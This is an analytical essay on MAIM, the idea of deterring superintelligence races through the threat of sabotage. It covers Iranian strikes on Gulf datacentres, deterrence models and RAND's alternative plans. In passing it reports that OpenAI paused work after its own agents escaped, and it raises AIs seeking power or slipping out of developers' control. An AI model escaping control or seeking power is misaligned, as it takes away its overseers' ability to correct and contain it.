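The datacentres themselves did not recover. AWS divides each region into availability zones, groups of datacentres that are meant to fail independently, and the strikes knocked out two of the three in the UAE. Haranas reports that in September, more than six months later, AWS announced it could not restore data stored only in one of those zones. AWS had also lost its Bahrain region. It had at first reported damage to a single site there, but InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that the damage eventually spanned several zones and exceeded what the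 system was designed to withstand. The company was replacing equipment and promised an update "in the coming months".

Most customers had resumed work in other regions by then, using backups or data they could still copy. So the drone attack put some buildings out of use for at least half a year, but many of the organisations that relied on them moved elsewhere within days or weeks.

A frontier AI project would fall somewhere between the two. Its developer can copy the saved models to another continent in advance. But a large training run needs tens of thousands of scarce, advanced chips in one place or closely connected, while a bank's software can run on a small amount of ordinary computing. If the developer had no spare cluster, losing its main site could delay it by months, though it would recover faster if it could take chips from paying customers.

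The strikes are good evidence that ordinary datacentres are fragile, which supports Hendrycks and colleagues. They are weaker evidence that China could stop an American project, because Gulf cities are within easy range of Iranian drones, whereas the United States and China are an ocean apart and have much stronger defences. The strikes reportedly disrupted banking, payments and deliveries, and there was no sign that a frontier training run was under way at the sites.

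Iran does not seem to have been trying to slow down AI either. Its Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) treats this motive as plausible, citing the use of Anthropic's Claude, which runs on AWS, for intelligence and target identification during the war. It is unclear whether the damaged sites handled any of that work. Cobb County Courier's *Why Iran targeted Amazon data centers* suggests Iran may instead have wanted to unsettle the global economy and attract attention.

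### How the UAE responded

The attacks have made at least one government less willing to leave its datacentres exposed. The UAE had planned a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi with American companies, one of the largest outside the United States. The first phase, a $30 billion cluster called Stargate UAE, is near an air base that hosts American troops. In April, Iran's armed forces published a video with a map of the site and a warning that it could be a target.

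Officials now expect to spread most of the campus across the country, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). They are considering building underground, with the most sensitive facilities inside mountains, and the redesign includes interceptors against drones and missiles. The first phase will probably stay where it is, with some added protection. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, says work is progressing as planned. It is unclear how much the changes would cost or how long they would take.

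Dispersing datacentres could make sabotage much harder. A datacentre of about 40 megawatts can complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, on the assumptions used earlier. If the UAE split its 5 gigawatts into sites of that size, it would have 125. An attacker would face a target list like the one the RAND researchers described, in one small country. The sites would be less convenient for a single enormous run, but developers could use them for experiments, for running AI researchers or for several smaller runs at once.

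The UAE is protecting itself against Iran, and has no superintelligence project of its own that China would need to deter. But air-defence interceptors, or building a datacentre inside a mountain, protect chips from any attacker, at least to some extent. A promise between Washington and Beijing not to harden AI datacentres would therefore have to cover American chips in countries that have good reasons to harden their datacentres and would not be party to the agreement.

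## Whether the threat would stop a state from racing

A state that is considering a bid for superintelligence has to weigh what it might win against the chance that a rival sabotages the project. Let *m* be the chance that sabotage ends the project, and *c* the chance that the state loses control of a superintelligence it does build. Controlled superintelligence is worth *V* to the state, and a loss of control costs it *L*. Sabotage costs it *E*, which includes the wasted investment and any wider conflict. The state can then expect racing to bring it

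(1 − *m*) · [(1 − *c*)·*V* − *c*·*L*] − *m*·*E*.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that *V* is 100, *L* is 200, *c* is 0.1 and *E* is 50. The bracket, which is the value of racing if nobody interferes, is then 90 − 20 = 70. If the chance of sabotage is 50%, racing is worth 35 − 25 = 10, so the state should race. If the chance is 70%, racing is worth 21 − 35 = −14, so the state should hold back.

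This assumes that the state loses nothing by holding back, but the rival may then build superintelligence first. If that risk amounts to a loss of 20 for the state, racing is again the better choice even when the chance of sabotage is 70%, because the loss from racing is only 14. The next table shows how likely sabotage has to be before the state does better by holding back.

| Cost of holding back | Chance of sabotage needed to deter |
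|---|---|
| 0 | 58% |
| 20 | 75% |
| 40 | 92% |
| 50 | 100% |

In the last row, a state loses as much by holding back as it would from sabotage. The RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr think states are roughly in this position. They argue, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that a state that halts its own AI development loses the programme, just as it would in a maiming attack. If so, the state should race however likely sabotage is, since racing at least gives it a chance of winning.

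The RAND objection is overstated. MAIM asks states to give up destabilising projects, and a state that complied could still develop and sell other AI. A state can also lose more than the programme if sabotage leads to a wider conflict.

A state loses less by holding back if it can threaten to sabotage its rival in turn. Suppose the loss of 20 comes from a 20% chance that the rival builds superintelligence and does 100 units of harm. If the state's own threats halve that chance, the loss falls to 10, and the chance of sabotage needed to deter the state from racing falls from 75% to 67%. A state would therefore have more reason to race if it could no longer reach its rival's datacentres.

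### Whether a rival would carry out the threat

Abecassis's checklist in MIRI's essay has seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the red line. The other four are that the threatening state can carry out its threat, that it is willing to do so, that the threat outweighs the gains from racing, and that the racing state responds to incentives.

The value of *m* depends on the rival's capability and will, because the rival has to notice the project in time, decide to attack and then succeed. Even if each step is 90% likely, the chance of all three is only 73%, just short of the 75% needed to deter racing when holding back means a loss of 20. Delaney's estimates give a 42% chance that China would both fear disempowerment and impose a six-month delay. If *m* were that low, racing would be worth about 20.

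More than one rival might attack, however. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state can expect sabotage if any rival thinks its project too dangerous. If two rivals each had an independent 42% chance of stopping the project, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 66%, and with three rivals it would be 80%. But few states could sabotage the project, and their chances would not be independent. A project that China couldn't find would probably be hard for Russia to find too, and each government might wait for another to take the risk.

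Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could attack datacentres and also block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), are more doubtful about cyberattacks, noting that few have done great damage, even in wars involving the leading cyber powers. A frontier project could also set its own AIs to find and fix weaknesses in its software.

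Wildeford and Delaney object that the threat of retaliation can deter a state from carrying out sabotage. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might therefore choose to risk American domination rather than nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja cite similar American warnings as proof that deterrence can work without a precise red line. If those warnings work, they may also deter China from attacking American datacentres, at least where Washington would treat the attack as one on critical infrastructure.

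Wildeford and Delaney describe how the United States could take advantage of this by committing in advance to massive retaliation, hardening its AI projects, and making it hard for China to judge how advanced those projects are. They call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines and escalation ladders.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not require anyone to know who carried out an attack. The prospect of losing a project can deter a state even if it would never identify the saboteur, and a state can hardly retaliate against an unknown attacker. This is a good answer for covert sabotage, but covert sabotage would mostly cause delays. An attack big enough to end a project would be much harder to disguise, so the saboteur would risk retaliation.

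Barnett and Scher list three precedents for sabotaging a rival's weapons programme: Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's nuclear work, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. These show that governments will carry out such sabotage. But the Allies were already at war with Germany, and Iran and North Korea were far weaker than the United States, so the three cases provide little evidence about whether China would attack an American project in peacetime.

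Norms are another obstacle, since governments regard training an AI model as normal and firing missiles at a datacentre as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials come to understand the stakes, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. But governments accepted mutual assured destruction after seeing what nuclear weapons could do. MAIM has to work before anyone has built a superintelligence, so leaders would have to change their minds based on forecasts.

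### Whether the threat would hurt enough

Abecassis doubts that the threat is strong enough. A government that expects superintelligence to bring lasting security, or fears that its rival will get there first, may see a delay as a minor setback. The formula assumed that sabotage ends the project. If a sabotaged project instead keeps half its original value, or 35 units, sabotage leaves the state with 35 − 50 = −15 rather than −50. With a 70% chance of sabotage, racing is then worth 21 − 10.5 = 10.5, so the state should race.

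To deter this state if it would lose 20 by holding back, the rival would need to raise *E* from 50 to about 94. Ruining more training runs might not be enough, so Abecassis thinks the rival would probably have to threaten things unrelated to AI. That would change MAIM from deterrence by denial to deterrence by punishment, which strategists often consider less stable.

Leaders may not decide by averages, though. In the example with a 50% chance of sabotage, racing is worth 10 on average, but the state has a 50% chance of losing 50, a 45% chance of gaining 100 and a 5% chance of losing 200. Abecassis accepts that cautious leaders might refuse this gamble, which would help MAIM deter them. But holding back is also a gamble if the rival may build superintelligence first, and leaders who fear that outcome more than any other will race to avoid it.

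Private companies do most of the work on frontier AI, which makes it harder to judge how a state would respond to the threat. A company that succeeded would keep some of the gains, while the whole country would suffer in a conflict. The threat therefore has to persuade a government to restrain its companies. Abecassis worries that a government might not do so, for fear of hurting its own chance of winning. Domestic politics could make a settlement either more or less likely. Wildeford and Delaney expect some American politicians to call a settlement with China weakness or surrender to blackmail, but they also think anti-war feeling could push the country into a settlement it should refuse.

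### Steering a race that a threat cannot stop

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM can be useful even if it does not prevent superintelligence, because threats aimed at recursion could steer a determined state towards a safer method. In the next example, a state can either start an intelligence recursion or use a slower method that keeps people more involved. The slower method reduces the chance of losing control from 10% to 5%, but it also reduces the value of success from 100 to 60.

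| Situation | Value of recursion | Value of slower method |
|---|---|---|
| No threat of sabotage | 70 | 47 |
| 70% chance of sabotage for recursion, 20% for the slower method | −14 | 28 |
| 70% chance of sabotage for both | −14 | −21 |

The state prefers recursion if nobody threatens it. A threat aimed mainly at recursion makes the state switch to the safer method, which halves the risk of losing control even though the state keeps racing. This is probably the best argument for MAIM as something short of a complete barrier, but it depends on the saboteur being able to tell the two methods apart. If the saboteur can't, as in the last row, the threat gives the state no reason to choose the safer method.

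If a state used a slower method, a rival that mainly feared domination would gain less than one that feared an accident. The state could still develop a superintelligence under its control, but it would take longer.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that hardening a project against sabotage takes resources away from research. In the original example, hardening that cut the chance of sabotage from 70% to 40% would raise the value of racing from −14 to 22. Holding back is worth 0, so the state should be willing to give up as much as 22 units for the hardening, more than a fifth of what controlled superintelligence is worth. The diversion of resources alone would deter this state only if it were very large. A smaller diversion could still slow the project and give rivals more time.

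They also reply that if a state hardens its project, refuses to negotiate and ignores milder attacks, its rivals can be more confident that it is trying to dominate them.

Hardened datacentres alone are weak evidence that a project is a bid for dominance. Suppose a fifth of large projects are such bids, and nine in ten of those harden their datacentres. If six in ten harmless projects do the same to protect against thieves or drones, hardening raises the chance that a project is a bid from 20% to only 27%. Refusing inspections after repeated warnings would be stronger evidence. If nine in ten bids did that but only one in ten harmless projects did, a refusal would raise the chance from 20% to 69%.

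### What the game-theoretic models add

The racing formula used a fixed number for a state's loss from holding back, but that loss depends on what the other state does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum analyze the two states' choices together, starting with the situation as supporters of racing see it and changing one payoff at a time. The table shows one state's payoffs, and the other state's are the same with the roles reversed.

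| Assumption added | Neither races | Only this state races | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the view of those who favour racing) | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A race makes catastrophe more likely | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning may not bring dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation and deterrence make restraint safer | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if neither raced. The bottom row is a stag hunt, in which a state does best by holding back if it trusts its rival to do the same, and by racing if it doesn't. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the order of the payoffs matters, not their exact values.

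They conclude that racing is in nobody's interest, but that conclusion depends mostly on the last step. In the third row, racing is as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. A state with any doubt that its rival will hold back should therefore race. It has a positive reason to hold back only when mutual restraint becomes more valuable than winning alone.

A threat of sabotage could also change the game by lowering the payoff from racing. In the second row, a cut of two units would leave 2 for racing alone and −1 when both race. Holding back would then be better whatever the other state did. A cut of only half a unit would not change which choice is better.

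Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum nevertheless give deterrence only cautious support. They think it could prevent a race for a while and leave time to make AI safer. They note that racing, like deterrence, increases the danger of nuclear war, but they cannot say which increases it more. They also worry that states in a standoff would train AIs to prevail over an enemy, which might encourage the AIs to seek power. They strongly recommend international cooperation, and say it "remains uncertain" whether states should pursue deterrence.

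*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why fear of catastrophe may not stop a race. It starts with a state considering a nuclear first strike. The strike has a probability *π* of disarming the enemy, which would bring the attacker a prize. If it fails, retaliation costs the attacker *D*. Launching it costs *I* in either case. The strike makes sense only if the prize is greater than

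[*I* + (1 − *π*)·*D*] / *π*.

If *π* is 0.5, *I* is 10 and *D* is 100, the prize has to be worth more than 120. If retaliation would be ten times worse, the prize has to be worth more than 1,020. The threat of retaliation deters because the state that strikes would suffer the retaliation and can avoid it by waiting. In the model of the AGI race, a worse catastrophe makes no difference to the decision, because a state that waits can still suffer a catastrophe caused by its rival's AI.

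The racing formula gives the same result if the rival is certain to race and a second project would not add to the danger. The state then expects to lose *c*·*L*, or 20 units, whether it races or not. That loss cancels out of the comparison. Leaving aside the harm of being dominated, the state should race if

(1 − *m*)·(1 − *c*)·*V* > *m*·*E*.

With the original numbers, this means a state races unless the chance of sabotage is above 64%, whether *L* is 200 or 2 million. But *E* still matters, because only a state that races incurs it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds no credible equivalent of a second strike in the AGI race. Sabotage could partly fill that gap by threatening each state with a harm it can avoid by not racing.

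Roussel (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, is more hopeful, concluding that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence if a second project added enough to the danger. In the same example without sabotage, the state should stay out of the race if joining would raise the total chance of catastrophe from 10% to more than 40%. If two governments both believed that joining would add this much risk, they would need little deterring.

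### What it means to call MAIM the default

Hendrycks and colleagues call MAIM "the default regime", but their paper is inconsistent about whether it already exists. They write in the abstract that MAIM "already describes" the position of AI superpowers, in the executive summary that states are approaching it, and in the introduction that it could emerge. They also recommend measures to maintain it. Wildeford and Delaney could not tell whether the paper was predicting how states would behave or saying how they should. They treated it as a prediction and judged that it would probably fail.

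Khoja acknowledged in a comment under their article that the paper could have been clearer. In his view, it describes a situation in which large AI projects are open to sabotage, and states have reason to attack one if a rival gets far ahead or seems likely to lose control. It recommends that states preserve this vulnerability as the technology changes.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is both a description and a recommendation. Khoja's description is mostly right about large datacentres, but it does not show that anyone is deterred. A government that has never thought about sabotage won't hold back because of it, however exposed its datacentres are. Hendrycks and colleagues write that states only need to recognise their situation collectively for the standoff to work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see this as a weakness, because governments must already believe in MAIM for it to work.

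There is little sign that the threat of sabotage is restraining AI development now. OpenAI still plans to build an automated AI researcher, and its pauses in 2026 followed escapes by its own agents. MAIM is better understood as a standoff that states could create, because AI projects are already vulnerable to sabotage, than as one they are already in.

### Whether any state has made the threat

In April 2025 Abecassis asked why nobody had yet seen threats or sabotage intended to stop AI progress, apart from export controls. One answer may be that neither government thought the other was close to a decisive lead. Another may be that sabotage had happened in secret, since training runs often fail for ordinary reasons and sabotage could be mistaken for such a failure. But secret sabotage would do little for deterrence, which Hendrycks and colleagues say requires each side's readiness to attack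 to be common knowledge.

Since then, Iran has openly threatened datacentres, but it has done so because of war. Egypt Independent reports that the Revolutionary Guard published a list of 29 technology targets in the region, including sites belonging to Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir. When Iran attacked an Amazon datacentre again on 21 July, it again cited the company's work for the American military. eWeek's *Iran Threatens 'Annihilation' of OpenAI’s $30B Stargate Data Center in Abu Dhabi* reports that Iran threatened Stargate UAE in April while President Trump was threatening Iran's power plants and bridges over the closure of the Strait of Hormuz.

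In the most recent threat, at the end of November, Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, warned that Iran could attack American-linked datacentres in the Middle East if the United States launched new strikes (Cook, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*, 2026). Rezaei said this could cause the "greatest economic crisis of the century". Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) had observed in April that such sites can be "held hostage".

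Iran is striking American datacentres to deter military attacks, so its red line does not depend on how capable American AI becomes. Its strikes still weaken the argument that American power would deter anyone from attacking American datacentres. But the United States and Israel were already bombing Iran when the strikes began, and China would have much more to lose by starting a conflict in peacetime.

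The closest thing to a MAIM threat has come from a think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington. Its *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published in August, recommends that the United States hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. The headline of Wilkins (2026), *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, presents this as a call to consider strikes on Chinese datacentres, but the recommendation in the CNAS summary is milder. Neither is a threat by the American government.

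No government appears to have publicly threatened to sabotage a rival's AI project because of the progress it was making. CNAS reports that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not yet as central a goal as it is in Silicon Valley, so Washington may not see a Chinese bid to deter. The American and Chinese leaders discussed AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. Either government could use that channel to warn the other privately about a particular project.

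## Whether standing threats of sabotage make war more likely

Nobody knows how two nuclear powers would behave under a standing threat to sabotage each other's AI projects. The nearest comparison is nuclear deterrence, where a government can wait after a doubtful warning of an attack because its submarines could still retaliate the next day. A government that relies on sabotage has less time, because its threat becomes useless once the rival finishes the project.

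Mazarr writes that MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD", which depended on neither side being able to carry out a successful first strike. He concedes that both superpowers considered weapons and plans for such a strike, but says their senior leaders always recognised that a large nuclear attack would be futile, whereas MAIM would make striking first a standing policy.

He and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, had warned where this could lead on 13 March 2025, six days after the MAIM paper appeared. They expected each government to watch the other's AI work with near paranoia, without ever being sure when the moment of danger had come. They wrote that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

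Hendrycks and Khoja reply that such critics hold MAIM to the wrong standard. They call the comparison with MAD a teaching device, and describe MAIM as a form of pre-emption that does not need retaliation to work, like American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They say it only has to last some years, until states can move to a more stable arrangement that they can verify.

That answers the charge of misunderstanding MAD, but it doesn't explain what would keep states from striking too early. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an opinion article by Hendrycks and Schmidt in TIME, says that under MAD the fear of nuclear retaliation discourages each side from striking first. MAIM needs something else to discourage early strikes. The Iranian example is not encouraging either. Hendrycks and Khoja wrote in September 2025, and by the following February the United States and Israel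 were bombing Iran. The war may have had other causes, but Iran was much weaker than its attackers and, unlike China, had no nuclear weapons.

The two sides also disagree about who the aggressor would be. Rehman and colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive." Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this describes the bid for total dominance, which could itself count as an act of war, and that sabotage would be self-defence. Sabotage may not qualify as self-defence under the law, however. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Mueller notes that a pre-emptive war may be legal but a preventive one usually isn't, and that an attack on an unfinished AI project would normally be preventive.

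### Why states fight when power is shifting

The political scientist James Fearon gave a well-known explanation of preventive war in his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*. He argued that because war is costly, there is nearly always a settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. One reason they may fail to reach it is that each has private information about its strength and a motive to misrepresent it. Another is that the settlement may depend on a promise that one side will later have no reason to keep.

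Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100 units, and a war would do 20 units of damage to each. Today each has an even chance of winning, so fighting is worth 50 − 20 = 30 to either. One state is about to build superintelligence. After that, the other would have only a 10% chance of winning, and fighting would be worth 10 − 20 = −10 to it.

The stronger state could promise to keep 60 and leave 40 for the weaker state, and both would prefer that to war. But once the stronger state had superintelligence, it could keep everything, and the weaker state would still be better off not fighting. If the weaker state foresees this, it will attack now and take the 30. War can start this way even though neither government has misjudged the other or wants war for its own sake.

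MAIM can be understood as an attempt to stop the shift in power. If sabotage keeps the rival from building superintelligence, the weaker state never has to depend on the rival's goodwill. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly think that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. A government that can slow the leader down through limited sabotage has less reason to go to war.

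But Fearon himself doubts that AI would shift power nearly that much between nuclear states. His chapter in the RAND collection is about AGI, which he defines broadly enough to include superintelligence. He argues that a state could escape its rival's nuclear weapons only with a near-perfect first strike or a near-perfect defence. Either would require thousands of uncertain steps to go right in an operation nobody could test. The rival could also respond with decoys, by smuggling nuclear devices into the attacker's cities, or, if the oceans became transparent, by moving its missile submarines into a large lake.

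Fearon compares war between major powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually won. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. North Korea has about 7% as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion. In the example, if nuclear weapons let the weaker state keep 35 units after the shift, it does better to wait than to fight for 30. Fearon concludes that the prospect of a rival getting AGI first does not justify a pre-emptive attack.

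He worries more about crises that have already begun. He thinks a planned nuclear first strike is unlikely, but that each side's fear of the other could be dangerous in an intense confrontation. States might also take risks while rebuilding deterrents that AI had weakened. In his auction, the more a state cares about what is at stake, the more risk it will accept. This suggests a further problem for MAIM, because Hendrycks and Khoja expect both governments to believe that their survival is at stake. Both would then enter a dispute over a datacentre prepared to accept very high risks.

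Governments might also remain unconvinced even if Fearon is right about the weapons. Mueller notes in his own chapter that Japan went to war in 1941 out of strategic desperation, and he finds it plausible that Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in the AI race might feel similarly desperate.

### How a closing window changes the decision

RAND's researchers worry about a path to war that begins with doubtful evidence, such as the alarms discussed earlier, of which only about 30% were real. Suppose an airstrike would certainly end the suspected project but do the attacker 40 units of harm, while a real bid for superintelligence would do the same state 200 units of harm if it succeeded. Ignoring the alarm would then do that state 0.3 × 200 = 60 units of harm on average, compared with 40 from attacking at once.

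The government could also wait a month for proof and attack only if the bid was real. That would cost 0.3 × 40 = 12, provided that an attack was still possible by then. If there is a chance *w* that the window closes during the month, the expected harm from waiting is

0.3 × [(1 − *w*) × 40 + *w* × 200] = 12 + 48*w*.

| Chance that the window closes | Expected harm from waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
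| 0% | 12 | Wait |
| 30% | 26 | Wait |
| 58% | 40 | No difference |
| 80% | 50 | Attack now |

The evidence is equally poor in every row of the table. A government that thinks it has time will look for proof, but one that thinks it is running out of time will bomb a project that is probably harmless.

There is some sign that people reason like this. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of RAND exercises on how the American government should respond to the development of an AGI. Participants' recommendations depended on how much time they thought there was. Those who believed that the first state to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response. That would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures, during which somebody might point out that the evidence was weak.

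The lower rungs of MAIM's escalation ladder could weaken the incentive to attack. Suppose the chance of the window closing is 80%, and the government can halve it by spoiling a training run, at a loss of 1 unit. The expected loss from waiting is then 1 + 12 + 48 × 0.4, or about 32 units, compared with 40 for an immediate attack. A state that can covertly delay its rival can therefore avoid a war it might otherwise start, provided the rival doesn't respond to the sabotage by rushing to finish.

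Each government may also fear that the other is about to strike. This fear is especially dangerous in a nuclear crisis, because a first strike can destroy the weapons the victim would have used to retaliate. But if China destroyed an American datacentre, the United States would still have its missiles and most of its hackers, and could destroy a Chinese datacentre the next day. A state therefore loses less by waiting than it would in a nuclear crisis, unless it relies on the AI in the threatened datacentre to carry out its own attacks.

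Most of the pressure comes when a rival is close to an AI that could block any further sabotage, because delay then becomes very risky. "Hair-trigger" is a fair description of the last months of a close race, but much less so of the years before them. Kreps, a contributor to the same collection, worries more about those earlier years. She thinks the main danger is a long period in which nobody knows what anybody else's AI can do, and that a faster, more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage, another contributor, thinks speed is itself the problem, since rivalry leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety.

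Mueller sees another way a small attack could escalate. A state that is losing the race might willingly sacrifice its own AI project to destroy the leader's. The leader can't deter such a state by threatening that project, so it has to threaten something the state values more. An exchange that began with a damaged training run could then spread to targets unrelated to AI.

### Which dangers belong to the race itself

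Hendrycks and Khoja agree with Rehman and colleagues that poor intelligence could lead to a premature attack, and with Arnold's argument in AI Frontiers that a sudden breakthrough could catch states off guard. But they say both dangers come with any race to superintelligence. Spies already watch rival laboratories and military hackers prepare attacks on them, because that is their job even when little is at stake.

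Some evidence suggests that governments would consider attacking a rival's program even without a theory of AI deterrence. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) describes a game in which teams play governments and technology companies. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to keep the leader from deploying a transformative AI. The article appeared four days before the MAIM paper, so the players had not got the idea from Hendrycks and colleagues. Kennedy's advisers considered attacking China's nuclear sites decades before the paper.

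Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, reaches a similar result with a formal model that treats the race as a game between the United States and China. The simplest version is a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the two countries end up sabotaging each other without either having to declare a doctrine first.

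Root then adds "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes, and each makes the rivalry less stable. The result for repeated rounds is a little surprising, since repetition often helps cooperation by letting each player punish the other later. Repetition may matter less when one side could win so decisively that there would be no later rounds. The results are more hopeful when Root includes dangers that build up and threaten both countries, such as misuse and misaligned AI. These dangers could give the countries a reason to cooperate on nonproliferation.

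Root's result supports Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that the temptation to sabotage comes from the race. It also counts against adding the option of a pre-emptive strike, and the top of an escalation ladder comes close to adding that option. As with any such model, the conclusions depend on the payoffs Root chose.

Hendrycks and Khoja go too far when they write that escalation is "unavoidable" if states are rational and do not cooperate. Mueller points out that states have often disliked and feared each other, but wars between them are rare, especially in the past 80 years. He also thinks China might have no interest in a preventive attack, either because it would prefer to let the Americans build AGI first, copy their work and make better use of it, or because its leaders might doubt that the US government could control an AGI built by a private company.

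### What a declared threat would add

Unlike a race alone, a declared threat of sabotage would change how governments interpret accidents, among other things. When a training run fails today, engineers look for a software error or a faulty chip. If a rival had announced that it might sabotage advanced projects, the same failure could look like sabotage, and the government might retaliate for an attack that never happened.

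A public threat also makes it harder to back down. The Johnson administration could quietly accept a Chinese bomb, partly because it had not promised to prevent one. Mueller notes that American and Russian leaders have often failed to carry out explicit threats over the past decade. A government that had publicly threatened to attack over recursion would have to choose between attacking on weak evidence and showing its rival that the threat was empty.

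An enemy could also attack the exposed datacentres for any reason, as Iran did in the Gulf. Mueller gives the example of a war over Taiwan, in which either side might strike the other's AI industry to weaken its economy or armed forces. An agreement to leave datacentres undefended would make such attacks easier.

Hendrycks and colleagues, however, think that unrestrained AI development would raise the odds of a war between great powers. The measures they propose could also make some crises less dangerous. Talks about red lines could correct misunderstandings, and building datacentres in remote places would mean fewer deaths if they were attacked. If the threat of sabotage worked, it would also prevent some crises by discouraging the projects that cause them.

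Whether MAIM makes war more likely depends on how it changes both the chance of a crisis and the chance that a crisis becomes a war. Suppose that in a race without MAIM these are 20% and 10%, so the chance of war is 2%. If MAIM halved the chance of a crisis but raised the chance that a crisis becomes a war from 10% to 30%, the overall chance of war would rise to 3%. If it raised that second chance only to 15%, the overall chance would fall to 1.5%.

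Nobody has good estimates of these effects, but some parts of the proposal probably make war less likely and others more likely. Talks, inspections and hotlines would help in almost any race. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that states would agree to them without a threat. They may be right, but Washington and Beijing agreed to their AI talks in May 2026, when neither had publicly made such a threat. A declared readiness to destroy datacentres is much harder to defend as a way to prevent war, because it adds a new reason to fight and deters a rival only if the rival believes it.

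### Plans built on resilience

Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium would replace the threat of sabotage with a mutual pledge not to attack, which the United States could adopt as official doctrine. The United States and China would also work together on dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. To make its pledge believable, the United States would use new AI capabilities with restraint.

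The next part of Mazarr's plan is better intelligence. He thinks that knowing how fast a rival's AI is advancing will become more important than reports on its armed forces, and he wants governments to be able to tell who was behind an attack. The largest part is resilience, some of which is his substitute for a second strike. If the country can absorb an AI-enabled attack and retaliate in many different ways, no attacker can expect to escape retaliation.

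Mazarr admits that promises alone would not be enough, because the two governments trust each other too little. Fearon's theory explains why, since a promise not to attack becomes harder to keep as the rival gets closer to superintelligence. The leader's promise not to abuse its position has the same weakness. Mazarr can accept this weakness because he does not expect either government to face a single moment of decision. If he is wrong, these promises would probably fail when they were most needed.

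AGI Rideout, a strategy that Frelinger and Mueller published on 27 April 2026, depends less on promises. It aims to avoid disaster on the way to AGI however the race unfolds, and they say it is meant neither to win the race nor to slow it down. They want the United States to make its AI infrastructure more resilient and to develop ways to counter the new military capabilities that AI gives its adversaries.

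In the earlier example, the weaker state attacked because it expected to be left with nothing. If countermeasures let it keep more than 30 units after its rival built superintelligence, it would have no reason to attack beforehand. The plan therefore makes a shift in power less frightening, whereas MAIM would try to prevent the shift.

| Plan | Attacks on a rival's AI | AI infrastructure | Why a state that falls behind might not attack |
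|---|---|---|---|
| MAIM | States threaten them | Stays exposed | It can sabotage the leader's project by milder means |
| Resilient Equilibrium | States promise not to make them | Dispersed, hidden and hardened | It trusts the pledges and can absorb a blow |
| AGI Rideout | The United States tries to deter AI-fuelled conflict | More resilient | It can counter the leader's new weapons |

Both RAND plans deal mainly with war between states and do less about a project that slips out of its developer's control. Mazarr includes alignment work in his plan and wants early warning of such accidents. But a hardened project would be hard for anyone else to stop if its developer could not or would not stop it.

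### Whether to protect datacentres

Mueller's chapter shows why nobody can simply combine these plans. He sorts the ways to prevent an attack on AI development into protecting the target, threatening the attacker and reassuring the attacker. Leaving datacentres open to attack, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose, counts as reassurance because it lets the rival punish bad behaviour later. But Mueller writes that a state "cannot maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure."

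Choosing where to put datacentres also involves a trade-off between deterring attacks and limiting escalation. Mueller mentions that a state can make its threat of retaliation more believable by putting likely targets near its own civilians, since an attack would then be more likely to escalate. Hendrycks and colleagues want datacentres far from cities so that a limited attack is more likely to stay limited, even though this makes such an attack more tempting.

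Mueller favours protection because most protective measures, such as spare capacity, give a state little extra power to attack others. He also thinks it would be hard to make American AI vulnerable enough for MAIM to work, given its size, its redundancy and the number of private companies involved. Hendrycks and Khoja, by contrast, think an opaque race between heavily hardened AI projects would be likely to cause panic.

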